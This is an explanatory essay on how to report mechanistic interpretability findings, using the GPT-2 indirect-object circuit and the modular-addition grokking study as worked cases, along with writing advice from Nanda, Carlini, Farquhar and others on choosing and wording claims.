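# Writing up and presenting mechanistic interpretability findings

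## What is being reported, and why it is hard to report

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. A neural network is a very large arithmetical formula, and training, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers in it (the weights). Its builders therefore know what it does on the inputs they have tried, but often have little idea how it does it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts two ways of studying such a system. Behavioural work treats the network as a black box and compares its inputs with its outputs, while mechanistic work examines the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output.

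Modern mechanistic interpretability grew out of studies of image-recognition networks in the web journal Distill, and later moved to language models. An investigation typically produces notebooks full of plots, half-confirmed guesses and unanswered questions, which someone then has to turn into a write-up (any public account of the finding).

### One finding, and the vocabulary it needs

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

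GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which pick out earlier words in the text and carry information from them to the current position. Wang and colleagues found three heads late in the network that they called Name Mover Heads. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to the name that should come next and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the group computed what each head would write if it attended only to one name, and looked for that name among the top five predictions. It was there more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

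A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this name has already appeared". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat features as directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, partly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier they studied responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that turning a feature up or down should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

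A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The name-copying circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name occurs twice, others steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name. In *Zoom In*, the parts of a circuit are features, but here they are whole attention heads, so "circuit" can refer to different objects in different write-ups.

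Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity to see what the model loses. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, so they used the component's average output over a set of other sentences instead.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to measure its causal effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one of them pasted in at the same place. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to shift it in that context.

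A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers have used SAEs to extract millions of candidate features from large models. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, the article that introduced the method, traces a "replacement model", in which more interpretable parts stand in for some of the original ones, rather than the original model itself. The open-source software *circuit-tracer* therefore includes "error nodes" in the graph, alongside features and input words, to account for whatever the replacement parts fail to reproduce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit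 tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing the model's steps only "partially".

### Why a mechanism is harder to report than a score

A benchmark result is a number on a fixed test. Readers may dislike the test, but they can usually find out what the number counts. (Even here there is room for confusion. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small at 79.7% accuracy on the same name task where Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. The likely reason is that the higher figure only asks whether the right name beats the wrong one, and the lower one asks whether the right name is the model's actual next word.)

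A mechanistic finding is a claim about how a model produces its output, and an obvious test can seem to refute it even when it is true. Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, which might be expected to make the model fail if those heads copy the name. Its preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying. The finding that the Name Mover Heads copy the name still stands, but a casual reader will take it to mean that the model needs them to copy the name, which is false.

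The circuit as a whole raises the same problem. Researchers call a circuit faithful to the extent that it reproduces the full model's behaviour on a stated metric. With everything outside it ablated, this circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but that figure alone gives too favourable a picture. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads, scored about as well. Wang and colleagues then searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model. In the worst case, the scores of the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56. The researchers reported this and said that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

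Much of the evidence in this field is also qualitative. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves. They generated images that make the neurons fire strongly, and these showed curves. They also looked at which photographs activate the neurons, tested synthetic curves, rotated the pictures, examined the incoming weights, checked which later neurons use the output, and set weights by hand to build a curve detector that behaves much like the learned one. Together these make a strong case, but no single number summarizes it. Olah and colleagues acknowledge some anxiety among interpretability researchers that their work looks "too qualitative", and reply that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. The reply is fair, but readers of a write-up see only the pictures selected for it, whereas anyone with a microscope could look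 at more cells.

The field also has no settled standard for evaluating findings. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that it had no shared sense of how to evaluate its work. Six years later Barez and colleagues still describe its standards as evolving, and propose their own evaluation framework. Researchers who report a circuit therefore have to argue for a scoring rule instead of using an existing one, as they could in a benchmark paper.

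The methods also make findings hard to report. Neel Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* warns that an interpretability method can give completely useless answers if someone misapplies it, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is devoted to the subtleties of a single technique. Small details can matter. In the name-copying study, Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with an average over sentences containing three unrelated names. If they had averaged over their original sentences, in which one name always occurs twice, the average would still have contained the information that a name was repeated, and the ablation would have failed to remove part of what it was meant to remove. "We ablated the head" would describe either experiment. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), earlier work on ablation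 found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such seemingly insignificant changes, so a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

Even if the researcher gets all of this right, several incompatible explanations may still fit the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the full network's answers without error. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates (AND, OR and so on), and found about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate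 algorithms, searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Most of the explanations the search found contradict one another, though all of them meet its criteria. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

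Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks and that a large language model might be different, but they add that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale ought to show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that it persists in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the inputs and held the task fixed, the search returned circuits with different structures that did the same job. That would be fairly benign, since the diagrams would be different descriptions of one mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. The two results are in tension, and for most published circuits nobody has checked which of them applies.

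One response is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously. It suits readers who want to steer a model's behaviour better than readers who take "the network does it this way" as a statement of fact. Nanda recounts being very confident that he knew the algorithm a small network used, having worked it out before the key evidence came in. Follow-up work found that the network did something different using the same branch of mathematics.

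### Research debt

A finding with this many conditions takes effort to understand, and when it is explained poorly, every reader has to repeat that effort. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares learning a field to climbing a mountain on which each generation piles more boulders. Olah and Carter call the climb a debt that better explanations could have reduced, though researchers treat it as a rite of passage.

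Their argument rests on the fact that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If *N* researchers all follow one another's work, each needs roughly *a* + *bN* effort, where *a* is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and *b* the effort of understanding one colleague's. Putting more effort into explanation raises *a* but lowers *b*, which is multiplied by the number of researchers. When the total becomes too much, people specialize more narrowly and the field fragments. Olah says his average blog post has over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saves about 28 hours in total.

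The essay lists four forms of debt, which AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* reproduces:

- Poor exposition: no good explanation of an important idea exists, and everyone has to struggle through a bad one.
- Undigested ideas: an idea is still in its first rough form, before anyone has found the analogies and language that make it easy.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field gets stuck with the first formalism somebody happened to develop.
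- Noise: there are too many papers and no easy way to filter them, which Olah and Carter think is the main form that experts suffer from.

Interpretability terminology can be confusing. Heimersheim and Nanda note that activation patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, so a newcomer can read about the same technique under five names without realising it.

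Olah and Carter call the remedy distillation, and they argue that it is research work. Explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so researchers can't hand the job to less skilled outsiders or leave it to one textbook author. In their experience, many people want to do this work but find no career path in it, because colleagues don't count it as a contribution. Olah and Carter doubt that a wish to look clever is the main reason researchers neglect it.

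The essay offers no measurements, and its authors were launching a set of institutions to support this kind of work, so it is partly advocacy. Nanda's experience gives some support to its claim that people who have trouble explaining an idea often don't quite understand it. He says he has often properly understood an idea only after writing it up.

### What authors cannot see

Even authors who want to be clear still write obscure papers, because they have trouble noticing what they have left out. Nanda calls this the illusion of transparency in his guide. After months on a project, an author finds the question, the technique and the reasons for each choice obvious. The reader starts without that context, may misjudge even what kind of paper it is, and may well stop after the abstract.

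Missing detail does more damage in this field than unexplained jargon, the more familiar problem. Someone who has spent half a year on the name-copying task knows which sentences went into the average used for ablation, and may no longer think of it as a choice. But a reader trying to judge whether the ablation worked needs to ask about it among the first things. Nanda makes the general point that a detail that looks totally unimportant to the authors can reveal whether they misapplied the method. Authors won't find such gaps by rereading their own drafts, because they fill them in without noticing. He recommends getting extensive feedback and describing the work aloud to someone who then repeats it back. This advice comes from experience rather than experiment, but it is easy to try.

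How much context readers have also depends on where they find the work. A forum post appears on a site such as the AI Alignment Forum without formal review, and readers can dispute it in the comments. A lab web article, such as *Circuit Tracing*, appears on a site that the researchers control and can include interactive figures. A preprint is an academic paper that researchers post on a public server before peer review, or instead of it. A workshop paper is usually shorter, gets a lighter review, and goes to a specialist meeting, often one attached to a larger conference. A conference paper must satisfy several anonymous reviewers, many of whom will never have studied a network's internals.

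## Choosing the headline claim

An investigation produces more findings than readers will remember, so the author has to decide which ones to focus on in the write-up. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, treats this as a critical step in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. He published the guide in May 2025 as the fourth post in a sequence that starts with *How I Think About My Research Process*, and he assumes that the technical work is mostly done. His advice draws on supervising more than 20 papers, mainly in mechanistic interpretability. He warns that he optimised it more for finding the truth than for getting papers into conferences, and admits that he doesn't always follow it himself.

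### From a list of findings to a few claims

Nanda thinks researchers can start writing once they have learned something insightful that they could explain clearly to someone else, even if the project isn't finished. He says projects rarely feel done, so anyone who waits until no open questions remain may never start.

To find out whether a project has reached that point, Nanda suggests listing everything it has taught you, reviewing the list carefully, and ideally showing it to someone else. For each item, he suggests asking how comfortable you would be defending the claim that you have meaningful, positive evidence for it. He then recommends considering why anyone else might care and which parts were hard to do. He concedes that this is difficult for beginners and advises them to pick projects with an obvious story, such as a new method that beats the best existing one on some measure.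 This advice is less helpful for projects that try to explain a mechanism, because there may be no existing score to improve on.

The next step is to shrink the list. Nanda recommends describing the work aloud, planning a talk about it, or giving the notes to a language model and looking at what its summary leaves out or gets wrong. The aim is a handful of bullet points: one to three claims, a brief reason why each matters, and one to three key experiments for each. If there are several claims, they should share a theme. The author then attacks the result. Do the experiments support the claims? Could they be flawed, or could a reader misinterpret them? Could the evidence be true and the claim false? (The Name Mover Heads are a case in point, since an accurate ablation result could suggest that they do nothing.)

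Nanda recommends such severe compression because readers rarely take away more than a few sentences. They will forget details whatever the author does, and if the author doesn't choose what to leave out, they may forget the most important part. Even a careful choice doesn't determine what people remember. The title of the name-copying study refers to a circuit, but Nanda cites the study in his guide as proof that models can repair themselves after an ablation.

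A claim also has to add something to what readers already knew. His test is whether it should change the probabilities they assign to statements they care about. One of his papers found that a single direction in a language model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Other researchers had already shown that models represent concepts as directions, and it was well known that a little extra training could remove a model's refusals. The paper therefore had to make two new points, that *refusal* worked this way and that interpretability tools could switch it off cheaply.

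Nanda wants authors to check that their results are correct before they draft anything, if possible by re-implementing the critical experiments in a different way. He would ideally verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, though that number is a rule of thumb. Checking early makes sense because an author who has already built a story around a result has more to lose by finding a bug in it.

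### How many claims, and when to choose them

Other advisers also tell authors to cut, but they differ on how much. In *How to win a best paper award*, Nicholas Carlini (2026), a machine learning security researcher, allows exactly one idea per paper because he thinks readers who are offered several will remember none. He has won several best paper awards, though he attributes much of that to luck. He writes his one idea down well before he starts the paper, and if he can't find a good title, he suspects that he is trying to do more than one thing in the paper.

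Farquhar (2024), in *How to Write ML Papers*, asks for a list of two to four contributions in the introduction, each about a line long. When an author runs short of space, he would rather they dropped an idea than squeezed the prose any further. (Farquhar thanks Nanda for comments on a draft, so where the two agree they are not quite independent witnesses.)

Carlini and Nanda could both accept a write-up with one headline claim and two others that support it, because Carlini's single idea can include several experiments and extensions, and Nanda's three claims have to fit together. If a project had two separate findings that share a theme, Nanda might put them in one paper, but Carlini would want to split them.

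Carlini and Nanda differ more in when they choose the claim. Carlini often writes the best possible conclusion before doing the research. He imagines that every experiment has worked, and if he still has nothing to say beyond repeating the results, he abandons the project. He starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. Nanda chooses from what the project found. Interpretability researchers often can't write the conclusion in advance because they don't know what algorithm they will find, but they can still ask whether anyone would care about the answer.

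Carlini also sets a higher bar for completeness than Nanda's readiness test does. He wants a paper to leave no obvious improvement undone. For example, if a method plainly applies to another domain, the researcher should already have tried it there.

He also distinguishes what a paper contains from what it is for. One of his drafts offered a protocol for evaluating adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it. "Here is a protocol" would have been an accurate summary, but he wanted readers to learn that almost everyone gets these evaluations wrong and that they probably would too. Summary and purpose can differ in the same way in an interpretability paper, if the summary is "we found a circuit" and the purpose is to show that a popular method misses part of it.

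The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 11* start from the reader instead of the findings. They borrow a formula from the vision scientist Ted Adelson, which is to state a problem the audience cares about, explain why existing solutions are unsatisfactory, and only then present your own. The notes also warn students that reviewers will ask why it matters where a model stores a concept. This is a useful corrective to Nanda's procedure, which begins with what the researcher has learned, since a researcher can have three well-supported claims about a circuit that people studied mainly because it was easy to find.

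The advisers also differ over how hard authors should sell a claim. Carlini tells authors not to hedge in the abstract and to state the clean version of the result, provided it is true. Farquhar says the introduction may be "a little boosterish", within limits, as long as the limitations section is honest. I doubt this works, because by Farquhar's own account most people never read beyond the abstract, so few of those who see the boosting will reach the limitations section. Nanda wants authors to inform readers rather than persuade them, and to match the strength of each claim to the evidence.

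### A worked case: modular addition

Nanda illustrates his procedure with his own study of grokking, a pattern in training where a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly succeeds on those too. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) described the work that August in a long forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) turned it into a paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

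The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 is 120, which wraps round to 7. The group trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the kind of network behind language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those pairs right and nearly all the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to almost 100%.

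When the researchers examined the trained network, they found that it was doing trigonometry. It places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining rotations. For a frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, the steps are:

1. The network converts the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. It multiplies and combines these to get the cosine and sine of the sum, using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
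3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

One frequency isn't enough to identify the right answer. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network that the group studied most closely uses five frequencies, whose sum peaks clearly at the right answer.

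Nanda summarizes the paper in two claims. The first is that the group fully reverse engineered a tiny transformer trained on modular addition. The second is that the circuit forms gradually, well before the model suddenly improves on unseen pairs.

Nanda and colleagues supported their claim about the algorithm with readings of the weights and activations and with interventions. They replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five predicted waves. The sum explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and using it cut the network's loss (its error) on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. If the explanation had missed something important, relying on it alone should have made the network perform worse, so the improvements are strong evidence.

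To support the claim about training, the group needed to detect the circuit before it affected test accuracy, so they devised two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five key frequencies, and excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when it can use everything except those frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, ordinary training and test loss hardly change. But excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly depends on the key frequencies even for pairs it had memorised, and restricted loss starts to fall. Test accuracy jumps later, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removes what is left of the memorised solution.

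These measures work only in hindsight, because researchers have to know which frequencies the finished network uses before they can look for them at earlier stages. Barez and colleagues note that such progress measures typically depend on analyzing the finished network first. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen.

Nanda says the material was more like two papers, which had to share one page limit. The paper connects them with the argument that understanding a mechanism lets you measure its growth, and Carlini might well accept the result as a single idea. According to the paper's statement of contributions, co-author Jacob Steinhardt suggested this framing, while Nanda did the reverse engineering. This supports the advice to show findings to someone else, since the framing came from a person who hadn't spent months studying the weights.

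### What the paper left out

In the forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda instead called the link between grokking and phase changes his "most important claim". A phase change here means an abrupt improvement in some ability during training. He argued that a task with a phase change will produce grokking if you limit the data and penalise complexity, and he showed this for modular addition and three other tasks, including five-digit addition with 700 examples. He also speculated that phase changes are everywhere, and that the smooth training curves of large models are the sum of many small ones.

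The conference paper is about progress measures instead. The additional tasks are in an appendix. In a later review of his own work, Nanda says with some regret that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in another appendix because of peer review. The paper also gives more evidence for the claims it kept. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and found the same algorithm each time, with three or four key frequencies instead of five. They also varied the architecture, the amount of data and the prime number.

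This looks a lot like the procedure in the guide. Nanda had said in the post that extending the phase-change idea beyond toy settings was speculative, and the claims that replaced it were easier to defend. But the guide came two years after the paper, and he describes his breakdown as somewhat stylised for teaching. So the case illustrates what the procedure is meant to produce, but it can't show that following the procedure leads to better papers.

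The paper also leaves out some smaller details from the post. In the post's footnotes, Nanda lists things he couldn't explain, including a group of neurons that are always active for no obvious reason. He also says that training originally ran to 50,000 passes, but he studied the network from before a small, mysterious phase change at 43,000. The paper's main text gives the length of training as 40,000 passes and doesn't mention the later change. The tests still support the algorithm for the network as it stood at that point, but these omissions are in tension with the claim that it was "fully" reverse engineered, and Nanda concedes in his own review that the group didn't fully understand some details.

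In the same review, he says the paper's main impact was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible at all. He finds the two claims in his breakdown, the algorithm and the insights into grokking, much less interesting and thinks people overrate them. I take this as a sign of how hard it is to control a headline claim, since even its author may come to care more about why the paper mattered than about the claim itself.

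### How far the claims reached

Other researchers later ran experiments relevant to both claims. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some networks learn modular addition using the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues described, which it calls the Clock, while others learn a different procedure, which it calls the Pizza. Small changes to the training set-up can determine which one a network learns.

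This leaves the claim about one tiny transformer intact, but it undermines the broader claim that neural networks do modular addition this way. A reader could easily have taken the broader claim from the ICLR abstract, which refers to the algorithm "learned by these networks". The extra training runs and architectures gave that claim some support, but they covered only the variations the group thought to try.

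According to *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, the 2023 account of the algorithm also did not explain how the noisy signals of individual neurons combine into an exact answer. Later work suggests that the noise cancels when the neurons' waves are sufficiently spread out in phase.

The claim about training has held up better. Barez and colleagues describe a subsequent theory in which memorising and generalising circuits compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed: ungrokking, in which a network loses its ability to generalise, and semi-grokking, in which it generalises late and only partly. Other researchers could induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights. So the circuit does form gradually, but whether this produces the dramatic delay depends on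 the training settings. *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, which reworks the task in an even simpler network, makes a similar point. It also expresses less confidence that researchers will be able to extract such crisp explanations from larger models.

### Does looking for a story corrupt the evidence?

The main objection to this advice is that an author looking for a good story has a reason to leave out whatever spoils it. Nanda himself calls the temptation to ignore contradictory results one of the main traps of his approach. He answers that authors must spend much of their time trying to disprove their own narrative. They should assume they have made a mistake and ask what it is, get experienced colleagues to look for holes, and run new experiments on any weakness they find. When he reads a bold claim, he starts by assuming it is false, and usually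 moves on if he spots a possible flaw that the authors haven't checked.

I think this advice is good but incomplete. It relies on authors to find the flaw in their own work, though they have the strongest reason to miss it, and Nanda offers no evidence that authors who follow it publish fewer false claims. He was himself wrong about a small network's algorithm even though he had worked it out in advance, which should protect an author from fitting a story to the data.

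Reviewers may make the temptation worse. Bau Lab uses the name "puppy with six toes" for a fresh, delightful paper with an obvious flaw. Reviewers reject many of these even if the flaw is unimportant, while dull papers that nobody can find a reason to reject often get in. Bau Lab advises authors to fix the flaw and resubmit, but an author can also see that reviewers won't object to a problem left out of the paper.

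Still, if a paper gave every result equal weight, readers would have to work out the main findings themselves, without knowing which results were solid and which came from a doubtful run. Some results should be cut, but the reason for each cut matters. Readers lose little when a paper omits a fourth task that behaves like the other three, but omitting a result that would lower their confidence in the headline claim misleads them, even if it makes the paper tidier.

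Authors can apply that distinction to the original list of findings by asking whether a sceptical reader would miss each item they plan to drop. They can move the rest to an appendix or an accompanying blog post, which Nanda suggests for failed attempts, hunches and common misunderstandings. In the grokking case, the forum post serves this purpose, and a footnote in it mentions the change at 43,000 passes for anyone who wants to investigate it.

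## Wording a claim to fit the evidence

After choosing a claim, researchers must decide how strongly to word it. "Attention heads can take over from one another" and "attention heads generally take over from one another" could both come from the same ablation experiment, but the second claim needs much more evidence. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda distinguishes five kinds of claim.

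An existence proof shows that something happens at least once. Nanda's example is the name-copying study by Wang and colleagues, where other heads took over from the Name Mover Heads. One trustworthy example is enough, even if the authors picked it. To make a systematic claim, that something is common, researchers have to test a wide range of cases. Wang and colleagues studied a special case, so they couldn't have made a systematic claim about heads taking over, and they left open whether it happens elsewhere.

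A narrow claim is limited to stated conditions and needs evidence only for those. For example, a paper might claim that a method is the best one for two particular situations and one particular goal. A guarantee is a claim that something is always true. Experiments can't establish a guarantee for a language model, because it has too many possible inputs, but they can for a task like addition modulo 113, where researchers can check every pair of numbers.

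When evidence is tentative, hedging lowers the author's stated confidence but doesn't change what the claim is about. "This head may store the name" is still a claim about storage, and if the experiment only showed a correlation, "store" is the wrong verb even with qualifiers. Narrowing a claim usually helps readers more than hedging it, because readers can then see what the researchers tested.

### Which experiment justifies which verb

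*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level ladder. Observations show that two things occur together. Interventions show that changing one thing changes another on average over the inputs tested. Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't justify claims at a higher one.

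Claims that use "correlates with" or "is decodable from" need only observational evidence. Researchers usually get it from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A high score shows that the information can be extracted, but the network may not use it. Joshi and colleagues describe a case in which a probe could identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information the probe relied on had very little effect on BERT's own predictions.

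"Represents" is harder, because authors often use it to mean that a property can be decoded from the network's activations, while readers take it to mean that the network computes with the property. On the causal definition of a feature that Barez and colleagues use, authors need an intervention as well as a probe. Even that may be too weak, because adding a direction to a model's activations might make it refuse more requests, but the direction could mix several concepts or work in a way the model never does by itself. Joshi and colleagues would also want the intervention to work on other kinds of input and to affect little else. For SAE features, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, add a check on how many instances of the concept the feature misses, since a feature that is active only on nouns may still ignore many nouns.

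A claim that a component "is necessary for" a behaviour needs an ablation as evidence, but published advice differs on how much an ablation proves. *Verdicts*, a web page that proposes grades for mechanistic claims, accepts a component as necessary if removing it changes the behaviour more than removing a random set of the same size. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, which an average over many prompts can't establish. Their objection has less force in interpretability than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the component. But the result still depends on what replaces the component and on whether other parts compensate, as they did for the Name Mover Heads. Writing "ablating these heads lowered the score by 40%" avoids the dispute and is more informative than writing "these heads are necessary".

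Researchers can support "is sufficient for" by patching a component's activation into a run where the behaviour is absent and checking whether it returns, or by ablating everything outside a circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Both tests show only that the component or circuit is sufficient given whatever the researchers left running. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating attention heads and left the MLPs running, which are the layers between the attention layers that process each position separately. When they did remove all the MLPs after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task at all. So the 26 heads in their circuit are sufficient only in combination with the MLPs, whose role the study doesn't explain.

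"Implements" is the strongest wording, because it means that particular components carry out the steps of an algorithm. Wang and colleagues claim this when they say that their heads discard the repeated name and output the other. Causal scrubbing is one demanding test of such claims. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example of a component that only detects whether a number is even. Replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another should leave the output unchanged.

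Another test is to predict something new from the algorithm. If the model discards repeated names, mentioning the right name a second time should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition but weaker evidence for the whole circuit, and the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

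Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how well verbs match evidence. It covered 186 claims from 50 papers, and in 53.5% of the claims with valid scores, the wording could imply more than the method establishes. The figure fell to 47% when they excused phrases that may just be conventional. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the wording. Typically, authors used activation patching and then wrote that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the circuit".

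These numbers are rough. Language models did the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately about the claims, and humans set up checks against the original text for 12 of the 50 papers. The scoring also ignored hedges and any qualifications later in a paper, so it measures how a hurried reader could misunderstand a claim. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

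Two papers held up as models of good wording mostly use verbs that describe how a method performed instead of what goes on inside the network. This is safe, but if everyone wrote this way, nobody would say how any network works. It is better to state the proposed mechanism and describe the intervention that supports it in the same sentence or the next one.

### What the scores measure

Most of this evidence consists of a change in some score, and readers need to know which score. Activation patching usually involves a clean prompt and a corrupted one, where altered names remove the reason for the original answer. For a component *k* patched from the clean run into the corrupted one, Lan and colleagues define the effect as a difference in a metric *F*:

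effect of *k* = *F*(corrupted run with *k* patched) − *F*(corrupted run)

For the name task, *F* is usually the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a network gives to a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one, and −1 on the corrupted one after patching. The effect is −1 − (−3) = 2, a third of the 6-point gap between the two prompts. It would be accurate to write "patching this head restores a third of the logit difference" but false to write "patching this head restores the right answer", since the model still gives the wrong name a higher logit.

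GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the task is 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The metric compares only the two names, though, and the right name's average probability is only 49%. A circuit could therefore score well on logit difference while giving some third word a higher probability than either name.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside their circuit, the average logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10. Expressed as a ratio:

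faithfulness = *F*(circuit) / *F*(full model) = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 87%

The paper also uses "faithfulness" for the gap of 0.46 itself, and in that sense a lower number is better. By that measure, the cruder baseline circuit does better than the full one, with a gap of 0.1. The figure 87% also appears twice in the paper with opposite meanings, since the discrepancy of 3.09 in the hardest test is 87% of 3.56 too. An author who writes "87%" without saying what it measures could be reporting the best result in the paper or the worst.

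The size of the circuit is similarly ambiguous. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each position in the sentence.

A circuit that contained nearly the whole model would be faithful but useless as an explanation, so Wang and colleagues also test for minimality, which means that every component in the circuit contributes something. Removing components one at a time isn't enough to show this. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, and the test would wrongly dismiss both. Instead, for each component *v*, they look for a set *K* of other components to remove first, so that the effect of *v* becomes visible:

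minimality score of *v* = |*F*(circuit without *K* and *v*) − *F*(circuit without *K*)|

Every component in one circuit had some effect, but some effects were as small as 1% of the model's logit difference. It is therefore accurate to write that every head contributes, but not that every head is important.

Anyone reusing this formula should check it first, because the paper gives two versions. The one above comes from the caption of the results plot. The one in the main text leaves *K* out of the first term and doesn't fit the worked example that follows it. Lan and colleagues' simpler condition is that removing any component of the circuit must increase *F*. That makes sense if *F* measures the circuit's error, but not if it is a logit difference, which goes down when a useful component is missing. Their condition also has no *K*, so a circuit with two redundant heads would fail it.

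### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues compared how seven earlier studies had ablated or patched components and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they retested the name-copying circuit with different procedures, its score changed considerably.

One choice is whether to ablate whole heads or the connections between them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads, which affects everything downstream. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores were substantially higher. In the version that best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. A score above 100% is a mismatch, because the aim is to reproduce the model's behavior.

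Another choice is what to replace an ablated activation with. Using the value from a single other prompt gave lower scores than using an average over many, and averaging over fewer sentences also lowered the score. Ablating heads at every position in the sentence, instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out, lowered it too.

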